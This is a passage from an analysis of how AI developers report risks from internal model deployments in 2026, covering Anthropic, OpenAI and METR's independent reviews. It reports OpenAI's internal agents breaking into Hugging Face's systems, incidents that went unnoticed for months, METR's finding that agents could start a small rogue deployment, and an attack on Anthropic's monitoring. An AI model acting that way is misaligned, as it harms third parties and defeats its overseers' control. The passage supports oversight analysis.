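Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, between the report's coverage date and its publication. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found no new alignment problems in Opus 5.

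A comparison with an earlier model should work this way, and it saves a lot of effort. But six days later Anthropic disclosed the incidents that led it to change the rating for the Mythos class of models. Opus 5 hadn't become riskier relative to Fable 5, but the comparison relied on a judgement about Fable 5 that was now out of date. When a company revises its view of a baseline model, it should reconsider every model that it exempted from a full analysis by comparison with that baseline.

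### OpenAI's internal agents in July 2026

OpenAI paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one meant to work for long periods without help, after incidents that it disclosed in July 2026. A failure led to this disclosure, whereas Anthropic's reports had followed from a promise, an announcement and a schedule.

The timeline is clearest for the attack on Hugging Face in the same month. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. The first public warning came from Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own training systems, nobody outside the company could have raised the alarm.

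OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about the incident. But its framework didn't require a risk report, which would have explained beforehand why OpenAI thought it was safe to run the agents. Outsiders could then have compared that reasoning with the incident disclosure's account of what went wrong and seen which assumption had failed.

The attack wouldn't have set off a capability trigger, because it didn't change any model's scores. The 14 days that Delaney and colleagues allow would have run from 20 July to 3 August. If the attack qualified as a critical safety incident, California's separate deadline for such incidents would have been 4 August.

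| Case | What led to publication | 4-point rise on a general index | Change in risk, with 14 days to report | Report every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Promise about models better than Opus 4.5 | Probably no report | Update soon after internal use began | Date depends on the previous report |
| Mythos Preview | Announcement on 7 April | Report due once staff had run the tests | Update by 10 March | May, counting from the February report |
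| Model 2 | Regular Risk Report | None if compared with Mythos 5; due if compared with February's models | Update if riskier than Mythos 5 | First report after internal use began |
| OpenAI's agents in July | Attack on another company | No report | Update by 3 August | Next regular report |

The risk trigger does well in this table, but it would have worked less well in practice, because in all four cases the developer's own staff would have had to decide that the risk had changed. The January incident involving Opus 4.6 should have set off the same trigger but didn't, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the incident.

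### METR's review of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with tests of public models, published system cards and the results of its researcher's attack on Anthropic's monitoring.

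METR then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts it could disclose, and published its findings on all four companies. One finding was that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR is judging its own work here, but few other outsiders have had comparable access.

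METR reviewed the companies at a set time, so the review didn't depend on anyone deciding that a new model was significantly riskier than the last. Mythos Preview, for example, entered internal use eight days into the review period, six weeks before the public heard of it. A schedule set by an outsider helps protect against a developer underestimating its own models.

The companies had less control over this publication than over METR's earlier reviews. They couldn't veto the final report, and they received a courtesy draft only a week before METR planned to publish it. But METR is frank about what it conceded, apart from the option to leave quietly:

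- A company could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR noted this in the report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these concessions, which it made partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. The conclusions may well be right, but readers can't tell from the report which of the four companies is worst at judging its own models. Knowing this would help them decide how much to trust a company's own trigger.

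### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

Outsiders have also reviewed individual Anthropic reports, with very different levels of access. For a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) gave all the text redacted from the public version to METR, to its own Stress-Testing Team and to its technical staff more broadly. It asked METR and the Stress-Testing Team whether the redactions were appropriate. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report on 12 March 2026, a month after publication.

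METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in February's regular report and published its conclusions on 8 May. It issued one version covering the report as it had originally received it, and another covering changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public text. Publishing both was a good decision, because otherwise readers would see only a corrected report and a reviewer who agreed with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also drew on non-public evidence from earlier work, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

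By 8 May, however, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 73 days. The review could still help readers judge Anthropic's methods, but it was too late to affect the decision to start using a stronger model.

The review of the August report's misalignment section was slower and narrower. Jurkovic and colleagues published it on 20 October, 67 days after the report and 97 days after the date the report describes. They call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access.

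Testing before a release is quicker. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before it came out, and Anthropic reported that the findings agreed with its own assessment of the risk from automated research. This kind of check wouldn't help with a model like Model 2, which has no release date. An outside tester could instead examine such a model during the limited stage of internal use, when a bad result could still stop wider use.

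### Whether companies have reasons to get it wrong

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead people in disclosures about internal use. Anthropic's August report partly supports this view. The company told the public about its best model, which it had no plan to sell, and raised its estimate of the risk. It also admitted to a serious lapse in safeguards, which lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, says Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to.

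But a company can reach a convenient answer without misleading anyone. Suppose staff want to keep using a model like Model 2 without writing a separate report on it. They could sincerely conclude from its 1.5-point rise on the general index that it isn't significantly riskier, while other staff could sincerely conclude from its 12.5-point rise on CoBench that it is. The incentive to lie may be weak, but a much weaker one is enough to influence which of two reasonable tests staff choose.

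A company also has an incentive to decide that a model isn't significantly different and so doesn't need a report, because a report takes staff time to write and draws attention from competitors, journalists and politicians. The incentive is small for any one model, but a company that trains many exploratory versions makes this decision many times.

thezvi expects companies to depart from their own rules in both directions. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find a way round it. If a model was obviously dangerous but hadn't crossed the threshold, the company would act as if it had. The second habit is reassuring, and it is a point in favour of letting people use judgement. The first makes any written trigger less useful to outsiders, because they can't know beforehand whether the company will honour it.

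Honest failures of oversight seem a bigger problem than deception so far. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar points out that one of the cybersecurity incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

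#### Other people who could check

Anthropic's staff are best placed to notice a missing report. In March 2026 the company published a policy that gives employees more ways to report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including informal inquiries. An employee who knew that a team had given an internal model new permissions could ask why nobody had written an update. This works only if the employee knows that the rule exists and that the change matters, and "significantly riskier" is so vague that an employee would find it hard to show that a change qualifies.

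The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to ask for an outside review of the August report, and thezvi thinks it should ask for one of the next report. A member of Congress can send the company questions in a letter, but can't compel it to hand over its records that way.

Anthropic's planned share sale adds investors to this list. According to IBTimes UK, the company acknowledged in the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026 that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. A company can face legal claims if it misleads investors, so it has a stronger reason to be candid in such a filing than in a voluntary report. But in the filing Anthropic describes risks to the business in general terms, and doesn't say which internal model staff are using or whether that model needs its own report.

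An outside check can help even before the outsider reaches a conclusion. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.
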